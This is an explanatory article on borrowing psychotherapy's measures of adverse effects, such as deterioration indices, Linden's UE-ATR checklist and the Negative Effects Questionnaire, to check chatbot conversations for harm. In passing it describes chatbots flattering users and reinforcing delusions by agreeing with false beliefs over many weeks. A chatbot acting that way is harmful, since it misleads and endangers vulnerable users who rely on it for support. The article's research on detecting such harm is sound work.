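# Using psychotherapy's measures of adverse effects to check chatbot conversations for harm

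## What a harm check is, and the terms it needs

Psychotherapy can make people worse as well as better, and researchers have spent decades developing ways to detect when it does harm. Their tools include questionnaires for patients, checklists for therapists and rules for reporting harm in clinical trials. Since 2025, some researchers have tried to adapt these tools to chatbots, because many people now bring chatbots the kinds of problems that others bring to a therapist. These researchers hope to produce a harm check, a rule that states what evidence of harm to look for in chatbot use, how to score it, and what follows from a positive result.

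An ordinary case shows why such a rule is hard to write. A woman who feels low talks to a chatbot about it every night for a month, and by the end she feels worse. During the same month, her employer cuts her hours, she begins to sleep badly, and she stops phoning a friend she used to call most evenings. To conclude that the chatbot harmed her, someone would have to know that she is really worse and not just having a bad week, and that she would have done better without the conversations, or with different ones.

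Her getting worse while using the chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. *No pain, no gain revisited*, a paper on patients' good and bad experiences of therapy, makes the same point about treatment by humans: some people are already getting worse when they start, and others suffer misfortunes unrelated to the therapy.

### Terms borrowed from psychotherapy

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce humanlike text. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. Older chatbots followed scripts, but ChatGPT and Character.AI run on language models. Psychotherapy is treatment in which a trained professional uses guided conversation to change how a patient thinks, feels or behaves.

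Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for the harms of psychotherapy. Herzog, Lauff and colleagues (2019) reviewed the instruments for measuring negative effects in *Assessing the unwanted* and found that researchers used "side effects", "harm", "mistakes", "deterioration effects" and several other phrases as synonyms. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that estimates of how often adverse events occur in human therapy run from 3% to over 50%, depending on definition and method. The terms below follow a scheme that the Berlin psychiatrist Michael Linden did much to develop and that later authors, including Steenstra and colleagues, have adopted.

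An *unwanted event* is anything burdensome that happens to a person during treatment, whatever its cause. Clinical trials more often use the term *adverse event*, also regardless of cause. The woman's bad sleep, her lapsed phone calls and her lost hours at work all count, although the chatbot is very unlikely to have caused the loss of hours. The threshold for "unwanted" is low. *Definition und entscheidungsschritte in der bestimmung und Erfassung von nebenwirkungen von Psychotherapie*, by Linden, Strauß and colleagues, includes anything problematic that a person would do without if they could.

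An *adverse treatment reaction*, or side effect, is an unwanted event that correctly delivered treatment causes. *Side Effects of Psychotherapy* (Linden, 2020) gives an example similar to the woman's case, in which a patient arrives with one isolated problem, the therapist turns the talk to bad events in the patient's past, and the patient soon feels that their whole life has been a mess. If the chatbot's questions did this to the woman, and a competent therapist might have asked the same questions, she has had an adverse treatment reaction. Distress can qualify even when the therapist intends it. Exposure therapy treats anxiety disorders by deliberately making the patient anxious, and Linden calls that anxiety a side effect, much as the loss of a breast is a side effect of treating cancer.

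A *malpractice reaction* is an unwanted event caused by wrongly delivered treatment. An example would be if the chatbot had told the woman to stop taking her antidepressants and her mood had sunk after she stopped. *Iatrogenic harm* is the broader medical term for harm caused by a treatment or the person giving it, whether or not the treatment was delivered correctly.

*Deterioration* is a worsening on a symptom scale larger than measurement error would explain. Suppose the woman's score on a depression questionnaire tends to vary by three points from day to day. A rise of two points over the month would then not count as deterioration, but a rise of eight would. Klatte, Strauss and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adverse effects of psychotherapy* that the term leaves the cause open, since a patient can deteriorate because of the treatment or in spite of it.

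*Attribution* means judging whether the treatment caused an event, and it is the hardest part of a harm check. Klatte and colleagues planned to review only randomised trials because, in their view, no other design yields causal evidence, though they conceded that such trials may miss harm that appears late. A single user has no control group, so attribution in her case will always be somebody's judgement. Klatte and colleagues hold that severe adverse events, meaning those that require some form of high-intensity treatment, call for a response whatever their cause. If the woman had tried to kill herself during the month, the first step would have been to get her help, and the chatbot's part in the attempt could have been debated later.

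### Which chatbots, and how many people use them this way

Distinguishing an adverse treatment reaction from a malpractice reaction requires knowing what correct treatment would have looked like. How far anyone knows this for a chatbot depends on the product.

Some companies sell a chatbot as treatment for a condition, usually based on a named method, and a reviewer can compare the replies with that method. Others sell wellness apps, which address stress or mood but make no medical claims, so they are not regulated as medical devices. General assistants such as ChatGPT are meant for any use. Companion characters, such as those on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) puts ChatGPT and Character.AI in one class, as products that do not claim to address mental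 health and have little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release. The studies it cites for possible benefits concern tools built for mental health, and it warns that these studies do not include general-purpose chatbots.

If the woman was talking to a general assistant, nobody had prescribed her anything, and it is unclear whether the questions about her past were poor therapy or just conversation. Klatte and colleagues would have excluded her from their review, since they accepted internet-delivered therapy only if a therapist had some contact with the patient. One way to handle such cases is to apply the standards of psychotherapy anyway. Steenstra and colleagues assessed chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI as if they were psychotherapists treating alcohol problems, because users treat them as therapists whatever their makers intended. A company could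 object that it never offered therapy and that the standard is unfair. The terms "unwanted event" and "deterioration" are least affected by this dispute, because applying them doesn't require deciding how treatment should have been delivered.

The dispute matters more because most people don't seem to use products sold as treatment. Among Americans aged 18 to 24 who use AI for mental health help, ChatGPT is by far the most popular, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026).

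The safest estimate is that one in ten US adults say they use chatbots for emotional support. It comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. A smaller share said they used chatbots for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five said they used them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

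Other surveys report higher shares, mostly because they ask a broader question or cover a narrower group. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support*, a poll of 1,519 US adults in September 2025, found that 22% had ever used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support, about half of them within the past 30 days. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study that found such use among nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress. By comparison, Pew's one in ten US adults is roughly one in five chatbot users, because only about half of US adults use chatbots. The study Gawel describes also counted coping advice and other help with mental health, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

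Younger people use chatbots for this more, and their use is rising. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people nationally, had gone to a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. About 43% of those who sought advice from a chatbot did so at least monthly, so the woman's nightly use is more frequent than most. In the survey of 18-to-24-year-olds that PhillyVoice covered, 3.6% used a chatbot for support every day.

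### Where the evidence can come from

The evidence about the woman's month comes from her own reports, the transcript, and what happens to her symptoms and daily life afterwards.

Only the woman can say how heavy the month felt, and psychotherapy researchers rely a good deal on patients' own reports. Patients fill in the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ) themselves, whereas the Unwanted Event to Adverse Treatment Reaction checklist (UE-ATR) records the therapist's view. But people can be pleased with something that is bad for them. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, and the researchers caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter.

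Asking the general public gives a more negative answer but is no better as a measure of harm. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, 17% think the reverse and a third are unsure. The question was about other people, and many respondents have probably never used a chatbot for depression.

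Self-report is also weaker when people keep their chatbot use secret. Linden's interviewer remarked in 2020 that patients often report the negative effects of therapy to their psychiatrist or general practitioner instead of to the therapist. Linden welcomed this because he thinks it helps if everyone who treats a patient monitors how the treatment is going. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who used chatbots for advice had told nobody. If one of them gets worse, a parent or doctor may well notice the change but have no reason to ask about a chatbot.

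A transcript is in some ways better evidence than therapy usually leaves behind, because it preserves every word on both sides. The woman's transcript would show any bad advice she received about antidepressants and the night she received it, but not whether she followed it. Steenstra and colleagues argue that harm in therapy builds up over many turns, through patterns such as invalidation, and rarely comes from a single, overtly toxic response. The worst outcomes, including suicide, may come only after a session has ended, so the transcript would not record them. They also warn against treating a user's unhappiness as proof of damage, since confronting a painful memory can be a necessary part of getting better. A program that flagged conversations by counting sad messages would therefore flag some that were very helpful.

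Symptoms and daily life are closest to what most people mean by harm. The woman could fill in the same depression questionnaire before and after, and someone could ask whether she is sleeping, working and seeing friends. But this evidence doesn't show what caused any change. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. Chatbot use may have caused or worsened the symptoms, but the study's senior researcher, Jon-Patrick Allem, thinks stigma is probably driving young adults to chatbots, which would mean that the distress came first. A survey that questions people once cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

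A workable harm check has to combine these sources, set a threshold for a positive result, and specify what happens after one. For example, the maker of a wellness app might ask its users to complete a depression questionnaire at the start and again after four weeks, and treat any rise beyond measurement error as a positive result. A clinician would then read the transcript and speak to the person. This check would flag the woman if her score had risen by eight points, and the clinician could ask about her job before judging whether the chatbot had caused the rise. A developer testing a new model before release has no users to ask, so it must work from transcripts alone.

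### The harms that get the closest attention

The main harms discussed in the work on chatbots are dependence, worsening symptoms and delusion reinforcement. Klatte and colleagues had already included the first two in their list of adverse effects of human therapy. Delusion reinforcement was not on that list, and concern about it has developed largely in connection with chatbots.

Dependence means relying on a therapist or chatbot in a way that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces their own coping or other relationships. The American Psychological Association's warning signs include preferring the chatbot to human relationships, hiding its use and spending excessive time with it. None of these signs is visible in a single reply, because a chatbot can send the same supportive message on the first night of use and on the thirtieth.

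Worsening symptoms are a difference between two dates, so a reader with one reply in hand has nothing to compare it with.

Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot's replies confirm or elaborate on a fixed false belief, or help a person act on it. Suppose the woman writes that her neighbours are sending her signals through the wall, and the chatbot answers that this must be frightening. On its own, the answer reads as ordinary sympathy. Whether it reinforces a delusion depends on how firmly she holds the belief and on which of her claims the chatbot has agreed with in previous weeks.

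## 1950s to 2000s: evidence that psychotherapy can harm

The best-known early evidence that well-meant help can leave people worse off comes from a crime-prevention programme in Massachusetts. The help was closer to mentoring than to psychotherapy. But the programme had a randomly chosen control group, which few therapy studies of its time had, and researchers traced nearly all the participants decades later.

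### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The physician Richard Clarke Cabot set up the study in the 1930s to test whether steady friendship from an adult outside the family could keep boys out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Psychologists paired 650 boys aged 5 to 13, matching them on 142 variables such as health, aggressiveness and discipline at home. One boy in each pair, chosen at random, got help. Counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys got no special services.

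Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the mid-1970s the criminologist Joan McCord went back to the records of 253 pairs of men, by then in their forties. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reported that the treated men had done worse than the untreated men on crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction.

The differences were modest. Equal numbers in the two groups had a conviction, but McCord found that among men with a criminal record, 78% of the 182 treated men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the 183 controls. Gottfredson (2010) reports the other results in *Deviancy training*. About 9.5% of each group had died, but the treated men had died six years younger on average. Of the men who answered a questionnaire, 29% of the treated group and 43% of the controls had white-collar or professional jobs. The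 treated men also reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness. Many other outcomes, including general satisfaction with life, did not differ between the groups.

Two-thirds of the treated men who responded said the programme had helped them, and some said it had kept them out of trouble. If McCord had relied on their answers, she would have called the programme a success.

It is unclear how much of the gap the programme caused, partly because of how the sample shrank from 325 pairs to 253. Welsh and colleagues attribute the 1942 cut to wartime shortages and note that when a treated boy left, his partner left too. But Gottfredson points out that staff mostly dropped treated boys who were doing well and needed little help. Their partners were dropped regardless of how they were doing, so the remaining treated boys were probably more troubled as a group than the remaining controls. When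 staff compared the two groups on 20 measures taken before treatment, 19 favoured the controls, though none of the differences was statistically significant. However, an early check of police and court records for all 325 pairs, which this problem could not have affected, also showed the treated boys doing slightly worse.

McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few were likely to differ by chance alone. Chance is a less convincing explanation because the differences were all in the same direction, but they aren't independent confirmations, since the outcomes are related. Heavy drinking, for example, can make a man lose his job and damage his health.

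The latest follow-up weakens the case further. By the end of 2017, Welsh and colleagues had confirmed the deaths of 91% of the treated men and 85% of the controls. They could not trace 13 of the controls and 5 of the treated men, which may account for part of that gap. In the matched pairs, the risk of death was 1.05 times as high for treated men, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with no difference. They also found no significant difference in deaths before the age of 40. They could not check whether the difference in crime lasted into old age.

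McCord offered several explanations for the harm. One was that the boys had come to depend on outside help and resented losing it when the programme ended. Another was that the counsellors had raised hopes that adult life then disappointed. She tested her explanations against the questionnaires and found some support only for the second, because the treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. In *Cures that harm* (McCord, 2003), she concluded that social programmes need testing for harm as well as benefit.

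### Bergin and the deterioration effect

Psychotherapists of the period worried a great deal about doing harm, but they had little evidence about what caused it, and experienced clinicians misjudged both which methods were safe and which were dangerous. Barlow (2010), in *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments*, recalls that his first psychotherapy course, in 1965, began with client-centred therapy, in which the therapist mostly listens and reflects back what the client has said, because the instructor thought beginners were less likely to hurt anyone with it. Yet in 1963 the psychologist Allen Bergin had published data suggesting that client-centred therapy was the only approach with evidence of making some clients worse. Supervisors also told trainees never to provoke more than mild anxiety, but by about 1970 experiments with intensive exposure had shown that patients with severe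 phobias could tolerate far more.

Meanwhile, the trials seemed to show that therapy neither helped nor harmed people much. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had argued in 1952 that patients recovered no more often with psychotherapy than without it. Bergin replied in 1966 that therapy did have an effect, but that it didn't show up in averages. He reviewed seven studies in which treated and untreated people had changed by about the same amount on average. In all seven, results varied much more among the treated people than among the untreated.

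Suppose, for example, that four untreated people improve by 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, and four treated people change by −6, 0, 4 and 10. Both groups improve by 2 points on average, but one treated person has gained far more than anyone in the control group, and another has become clearly worse. If therapy had no effect, the changes in treated patients should have been no more spread out than those in the controls. Bergin concluded that therapy was helping some people and harming others, and he called the harm the deterioration effect. He doubted that it was just the temporary dips that occur in therapy, because the treatments had lasted from several months to several years.

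The argument was an advance, but its data were poor. Bergin himself noted that the treated and untreated groups often differed in severity at the start, and that people in the control groups often found help elsewhere. Barlow adds that statistical tests for a difference in spread were not available, and that nobody could find out afterwards which patients had deteriorated or why.

Bergin also argued that between 5% and 10% of patients consistently deteriorate, according to Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016) in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*. Critics objected that he had not shown that therapy caused the deterioration.

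Later reviews answered this objection only in part. Bergin's 1971 update was the most relevant because it compared patients with controls. Thorpe (2012) reports in *Identifying and Predicting Deterioration During Psychotherapeutic Interventions* that 28 of the 32 articles Bergin reviewed showed some patients deteriorating significantly more than controls. (Barlow counts 30 studies in the same review.) In 1995 David Mohr reviewed 42 articles published since 1950 and again put the deterioration rate at 5% to 10%, though he criticised the methods of many of them. Thorpe's review of studies published after Mohr's review gave a rate of 9% to 17%. Estimates still vary with the definition of deterioration and the setting.

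Repeating the figure shows that deterioration is common, but not what causes it. Suppose 8% of treated patients get worse and 5% of similar untreated people do. Therapy has then raised the rate by 3 percentage points, so it would be wrong to blame therapy for all 8%. But if therapy also prevented some people from getting worse, it must have harmed more than 3% to produce the same total. Bergin's 5% to 10% is therefore best read as the share of patients who get worse during therapy. These reviews could not determine how many of them got worse because of it.

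Mohr did help to make the figure more consistent by recommending that researchers adopt a common standard, the reliable change index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax had set out in 1991. The index includes a numerical margin for measurement error, calculated from the questionnaire's standard deviation (how widely people's scores vary) and its reliability (how consistent its scores are, from 0 to 1).

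- The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability).
- A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large.
- A change counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, which measurement error alone would produce about one time in twenty.

If a questionnaire has a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, its standard error of measurement is 2.4 and the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3.4. A patient's score then has to worsen by about 6.7 points to count as reliable deterioration. A less reliable questionnaire with the same standard deviation would need a bigger change.

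Some researchers add a second condition for deterioration, that the patient's score must also have moved from the healthy range into the clinical range. This is a bad condition because most patients start in the clinical range and so can't meet it, however ill they become. The reverse condition, a move from the clinical range into the healthy range, is sensible for counting recoveries.

### Who decides whether a patient is worse

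In 1977 the psychologists Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley argued that people often disagree about what "worse" means, although all of the above assumes that they agree. In their model, the patient, the therapist and society each judge the outcome of therapy. The patient mostly wants to feel better, the therapist looks for a healthier personality, and society, including the patient's family and employer, cares about behaviour. Each can call the outcome good or bad, and all three agree in only two of the eight possible combinations.

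People can disagree about whether therapy has done harm. Suppose a man becomes more assertive in therapy and leaves a job he hates. He and his therapist are pleased, but his wife, who now has to pay the rent alone, may think the therapy has done a lot of damage. Rozental and colleagues note that a patient and therapist can also disagree about whether the anxiety caused by exposure therapy is harmful. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, most of the men thought they had benefited, which conflicted with court and hospital records.

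Strupp and Hadley's model doesn't say whose judgment should prevail, but it implies that a harm rate is incomplete unless it states who judged the harm. Two studies can report different rates for the same patients without either being wrong. Mohr therefore wanted researchers to gather several points of view. Therapists' reports especially need this check because, according to *Training implications of harmful effects*, therapists tend to underestimate how often treatment turns out badly.

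Another option is to take the judgement away from the people in the room and give it to someone who listens to the session afterwards. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, where Strupp and Hadley worked, built an instrument for this, the Vanderbilt Negative Indicators Scale. A clinician played back tape recordings of therapy sessions and rated them on 42 items, grouped into five subscales and scored from 0 to 5. Rozental and colleagues describe the subscales with an example of each:

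| Subscale | Example of an item |
|---|---|
| Patient's personal qualities | Unrealistic expectations |
| Therapist's personal qualities | Deficiencies in commitment to the therapy |
| Errors in technique | Inflexible use of techniques |
| Interaction between patient and therapist | Poor therapeutic relationship |
| Global rating of the session | Poor match |

Most of these items, such as a patient's unrealistic expectations, are warning signs rather than harms. The scale is therefore useful only if high scores are associated with bad outcomes and two people listening to the same tape give similar scores.

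It did badly on the second requirement. Rozental and colleagues report that agreement between raters was very uneven, as was internal consistency, the degree to which scores on items meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together. Several of the items require judgements that raters may make differently. One rater may hear a deficiency in commitment where another hears a therapist giving the patient room, so the score can depend partly on who is rating.

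The evidence on outcomes was also weak. The initial evaluation covered two samples, of 10 and 18 patients. With 10 patients, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so only very strong relationships would be detected. Errors in technique had the strongest link with outcome, but the results seemed to differ between types of therapy, and few correlations remained significant after the researchers controlled for the other subscales. Hardly anyone used the scale again outside a few studies of psychodynamic therapy.

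Still, the Vanderbilt group had tried to score harm from the conversation itself, as a developer must when the only evidence is a transcript. Replacing the clinician with a computer program would make the scoring much cheaper and let a researcher rate thousands of sessions instead of 28. But someone would still have to show that the program's scores match those of careful human raters and predict what happens to patients.

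### Recovered-memory therapy

A rater who hears one session at a time will miss harm that builds up over many sessions. The most disputed example is recovered-memory therapy. In the 1980s and early 1990s, some therapists, especially in the United States, came to believe that many adult problems came from childhood sexual abuse that the patient had forgotten. They tried to bring the memories back because they believed patients could not get better without them.

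A typical course might begin with a woman who has an eating disorder and no memory of abuse. Her therapist tells her that symptoms like hers are common in people who were abused. He asks her to picture what might have happened, sometimes under hypnosis, and to write down whatever comes to mind. She produces a vague image of a dark room. They return to the room over the next weeks, and each time she adds something. The image becomes familiar and detailed, as real memories often are, so she finds it harder to remember that she began by imagining it. When she says she isn't sure, the therapist tells her that doubt is a normal part of denial. He is the expert, and she has no easy way to check what he says. By the end she may be certain that her father abused her, and she may have broken off contact with her family.

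If a patient comes to believe during therapy that she was abused, and the abuse never happened, her treatment has given her a false belief. The therapist may have been kind and attentive in every session, and neither of them would have reported a problem. Suggestion and repetition could also turn a patient's mild suspicion into certainty. The recent concern about chatbot replies that confirm delusions centres on the same two processes.

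Psychologists tested whether suggestion could create false memories. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults a booklet describing four events from their childhood. Three were true and had been supplied by relatives. The fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall at around age five and being rescued by an elderly stranger, was false. The participants wrote down what they remembered of each event, then discussed the events in two interviews. After reading the booklet, seven said they remembered the false event fully or in part, and six still did in the interviews.

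Critics replied that most children get lost at some point, if only for a minute, so the participants may have been embellishing something real. Being lost is also very different from being abused. Kathy Pezdek and colleagues tested this in 1997 by suggesting two false events, getting lost and being given an enema. Three of their 20 participants accepted the first and none accepted the second. Other researchers later planted memories of more unusual events, though the proportion of people who accepted them varied considerably. The proportion also depends on what counts as a memory. A 2017 review of the implantation experiments by Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews found that an average of 47% of participants reported some experience of remembering, but only 15% were likely to have what could be called a full memory.

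These experiments used a few sessions of mild suggestion from a stranger. Some patients had years of suggestion from someone they trusted, so false memories could be more common in therapy than in the laboratory. They could also be less common, because ordinary therapists don't try to plant false memories, and it is harder to convince people that they were abused than that they once got lost as children.

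The other side of the dispute also had good evidence that people sometimes go years without recalling real abuse, or without mentioning it. In 1994 Linda Meyer Williams published interviews with 129 women whom a hospital had examined as children, about 17 years earlier, after reports of sexual abuse. When interviewers asked about their histories, 38% of the women did not report the documented abuse. Some may have chosen to keep it private, and some had been very young at the time. But it would be wrong to treat every late-remembered case as an invention, and clinicians feared that what some therapists had done would lead people to disbelieve real victims.

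In the 1990s, an American Psychological Association working group of clinicians and memory researchers agreed that most people who were abused as children remember all or part of it, that someone can remember abuse after a long period of forgetting, and that people can also form convincing memories of events that never occurred. The group could not agree on how often the last two happen. Studying the memories alone could not have settled the question, because a true memory and a false one can look the same without outside corroboration. It is well established that suggestive therapy can produce false beliefs, but the number of patients it happened to remains unknown.

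### Lilienfeld's list of potentially harmful treatments

The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld put recovered-memory techniques on a provisional list of potentially harmful therapies in his 2007 paper *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm*. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how often therapy in general makes people worse. Lilienfeld wanted to identify the harmful treatments so that therapists could stop using them.

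He set three conditions. A treatment had to have shown harmful effects on patients or on others, such as their relatives. The harm had to last, which ruled out short flare-ups of symptoms. And independent research teams had to have found it. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, a review of British trials, takes the third condition to mean replication in good-quality trials, which have a control group that a single case lacks.

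Barlow describes the two kinds of evidence that Lilienfeld accepted. The first is a randomised trial that was designed to show a benefit but showed harm instead. The second is a dramatic event that happens straight after treatment and is obviously connected to it. For example, "rebirthing", a treatment for defiant behaviour, smothered several children to death, and the cause is clear without a control group. Barlow thinks that one or two cases with a less concrete link would only be clinical anecdotes.

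*Single-session debriefing after trauma* is the best-known entry supported by trials. In critical incident stress debriefing, a counsellor meets people soon after a frightening event and encourages them to go over what happened and how they felt. Most studies found that it made no difference overall. In 2000, Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs published a trial of debriefing for people injured in road accidents. According to Barlow, they too found no overall effect at first, but suspected that they had mixed two kinds of patient, so they divided the patients by how distressed they had been just after the accident. Debriefing made no difference to those with low distress, but among those with high distress, the debriefed patients were considerably worse off than the untreated ones after four months, and still were after three years.

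Debriefing therefore hurt the people who seemed to need help most. This illustrates Bergin's point about averages, and any harm check that reported only the average user would have the same problem. Dividing patients into subgroups after a null result is risky, because with enough divisions, one will show a difference by chance. Mayou and colleagues had a better reason than most for doing this, since earlier findings had suggested that early distress mattered. A few other trials also found more symptoms in debriefed people at a later date.

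Barlow reports that some group programmes for adolescents with conduct problems have made their participants worse. The suspected cause is "deviancy training", in which teenagers encourage rule-breaking by laughing at or admiring one another's stories about it. In 1999 Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin described a trial in which high-risk young people met in groups to learn self-control. These participants later smoked more, and behaved worse according to their teachers, than those assigned to conditions without a teenage group.

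The same three researchers returned to the Cambridge-Somerville boys, about half of whom had gone to summer camp. Boys sent to camp more than once were far more likely than their matched controls to turn out badly, by about ten to one, while those who went only once were not. Gottfredson warns that the staff chose who went to camp and may have sent boys already in trouble. Her own study of an after-school programme gives more direct support. Observers saw deviancy training, mostly in loosely organised activities, and having more adults present did not counteract it. Some of the most effective group leaders rewarded deviant remarks themselves. In those groups, participants came to see illegal and risky behaviour as more common and acceptable than control students did.

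Barlow regarded Lilienfeld's list as a rough approximation, useful mainly for reviving interest in the subject. In 2021 Alexander Williams and colleagues re-examined the studies behind it, checking whether the original papers had reported their statistics correctly, whether the studies were large enough to detect the effects they claimed, and whether the data favoured harm over benefit. The strength of the evidence varied considerably between treatments, so a place on the list does not by itself prove harm. Small studies are a particular weakness because they can easily miss a real harm and tend to exaggerate the size of any they find.

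## The 2010s: questionnaires and checklists for unwanted effects

Therapists could use Lilienfeld's list to rule out debriefing, but not to notice that a particular patient was coming to harm in an ordinary, well-supported therapy. During the 2010s, several research groups built questionnaires and checklists for that purpose, some for therapists and others for patients. Who fills in the form matters a great deal, because that person usually also decides what caused the problem.

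### Linden's checklist for therapists

Michael Linden published the Unwanted Event to Adverse Treatment Reaction (UE-ATR) checklist in 2013, drawing on clinical experience and research into drug treatment. In a drug trial, doctors record everything bad that happens to a patient and consider afterwards whether the drug caused it. Linden wanted therapists to do the same, because a therapist who must first decide whether something was her fault may never record it.

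Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush (2018), in *Unwanted Events and Side Effects in Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, used the checklist to interview 100 therapists about one current patient each. All of them practised cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. One patient was a 27-year-old woman with depression, social phobia and other diagnoses. She left her boyfriend after she and her therapist had discussed the disadvantages of an exploitative relationship. Her breakup would go through the checklist like this:

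1. **List the event.** The therapist works through 16 classes of event, whatever their cause. They include new symptoms, strained family relations, sick leave and stigma. A very good relationship with the therapist is also on the list, because it can turn into dependence. The breakup belongs under changes in family relations.
2. **Note where in the treatment it arose.** Houben, Backus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the UE-ATR Checklist*, give eight options, among them diagnostic procedures, the choice of what to focus on, and the relationship between therapist and patient. The choice of focus fits best here, since the breakup followed a discussion of the relationship.
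3. **Rate how strongly it is related to treatment**, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (related). The breakup got a 5.
4. **Decide whether the treatment was correct.** Weighing up a bad relationship is a normal part of CBT, so the breakup is an adverse treatment reaction. If the therapist had ordered her to leave, it might have been a malpractice reaction.
5. **Rate the severity**, also on five levels. The breakup was "very severe", the fourth level, and the study put its duration at weeks.

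The woman was very sad about the breakup but hoped it would do her good later. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues concede that a therapist may list a breakup as unwanted when the patient sees it as wanted and beneficial. The woman's sadness meets Linden's low threshold either way.

The researchers scrutinized the fourth step least. The therapists received supervision based on recordings after every fourth session. The researchers had no access to the recordings but found no sign of gross violations, so they assumed that all the treatment had been correct and classed everything it had caused as a side effect. That assumption is reasonable for closely supervised clinics, but it would be hard to defend for an unsupervised chatbot. A reviewer with a full transcript could do better at this step if there were an agreed standard of correct treatment to compare it with.

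The results also depend heavily on the cut-off at the third step. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues counted only "definitely related" events as side effects, which gave 57 events in 43 patients. Including events that were "most probably" or "rather" related would have given about 153 events in 63 patients. Counts also grow with the length of treatment (the correlation between the number of sessions and the number of unwanted events was 0.55), so a count means little without the amount of treatment. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night will have more events to report than someone who sees a therapist weekly, even if each conversation is as safe as a therapy session.

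People can use the checklist fairly consistently. Two raters sorted 623 reports from therapists into its categories with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The therapists and the interviewer also agreed well on how far events were related to treatment (0.84, where 1 is again perfect agreement) and somewhat less well on severity (0.68). However, the interviewer had heard only the therapists' accounts, so she and the therapists could have agreed and still been wrong.

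Researchers have since adapted the checklist for trials, sometimes with drawbacks. In the trial described in *Walk-and-talk versus conventional psychotherapy for men with depressive symptoms*, psychologists completed a version of it online after every session, which shortened the period they had to remember. But they reported only events they considered related or probably related to the intervention, so they had to judge the cause before writing anything down, the order Linden was trying to avoid. If several psychologists each dismissed the same kind of event as a coincidence, nobody reading the log could notice the pattern.

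Another adaptation is closer to what a chatbot developer would need, because it is a precedent for judging the cause of an event from a written record. For *Metacognitive training in the acute psychiatric care setting*, researchers read ward staff's notes to rate how far events were related to treatment. But the staff had watched how patients behaved on the ward, while a chatbot transcript contains only what the user chose to type.

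### Building the Negative Effects Questionnaire

Patients fill in the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ) themselves. Rozental and colleagues deliberately wrote more items than they needed, 60 in all, based on a consensus statement by researchers, patients' answers to open questions in earlier trials, and the published literature. Five people who knew nothing about the subject then read the items aloud and said what came to mind, and the researchers reworded whatever was unclear.

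For each item, a patient answers up to three questions:

- Did you experience this? (yes or no)
- If so, how badly did it affect you? (from 0, not at all, to 4, extremely)
- What probably caused it? (the treatment or other circumstances)

The researchers tried the items on 653 people in Sweden. Of these, 189 had just finished a CBT-based smartphone self-help treatment for social anxiety. The other 464 had been in therapy in the previous two years and had responded to a newspaper article or a radio programme about the negative effects of therapy.

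The researchers next used factor analysis to decide which items to keep. This method looks for a small number of underlying problems, called factors, that account for most of the correlations between items. If people who report more anxiety also tend to report more worry, both answers may reflect the same factor. Each item has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely the two are connected. For example, "I experienced more anxiety" had a loading of 0.70 on the factor the researchers named symptoms.

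They kept 32 items in six factors:

| Factor | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 10 | "I felt more worried" |
| Quality | 11 | "I did not have confidence in my therapist" |
| Dependency | 2 | "I think that I have developed a dependency on my therapist" |
| Stigma | 2 | "I became afraid that other people would find out about my treatment" |
| Hopelessness | 4 | "I stopped thinking help was possible" |
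| Failure | 3 | "I lost faith in myself" |

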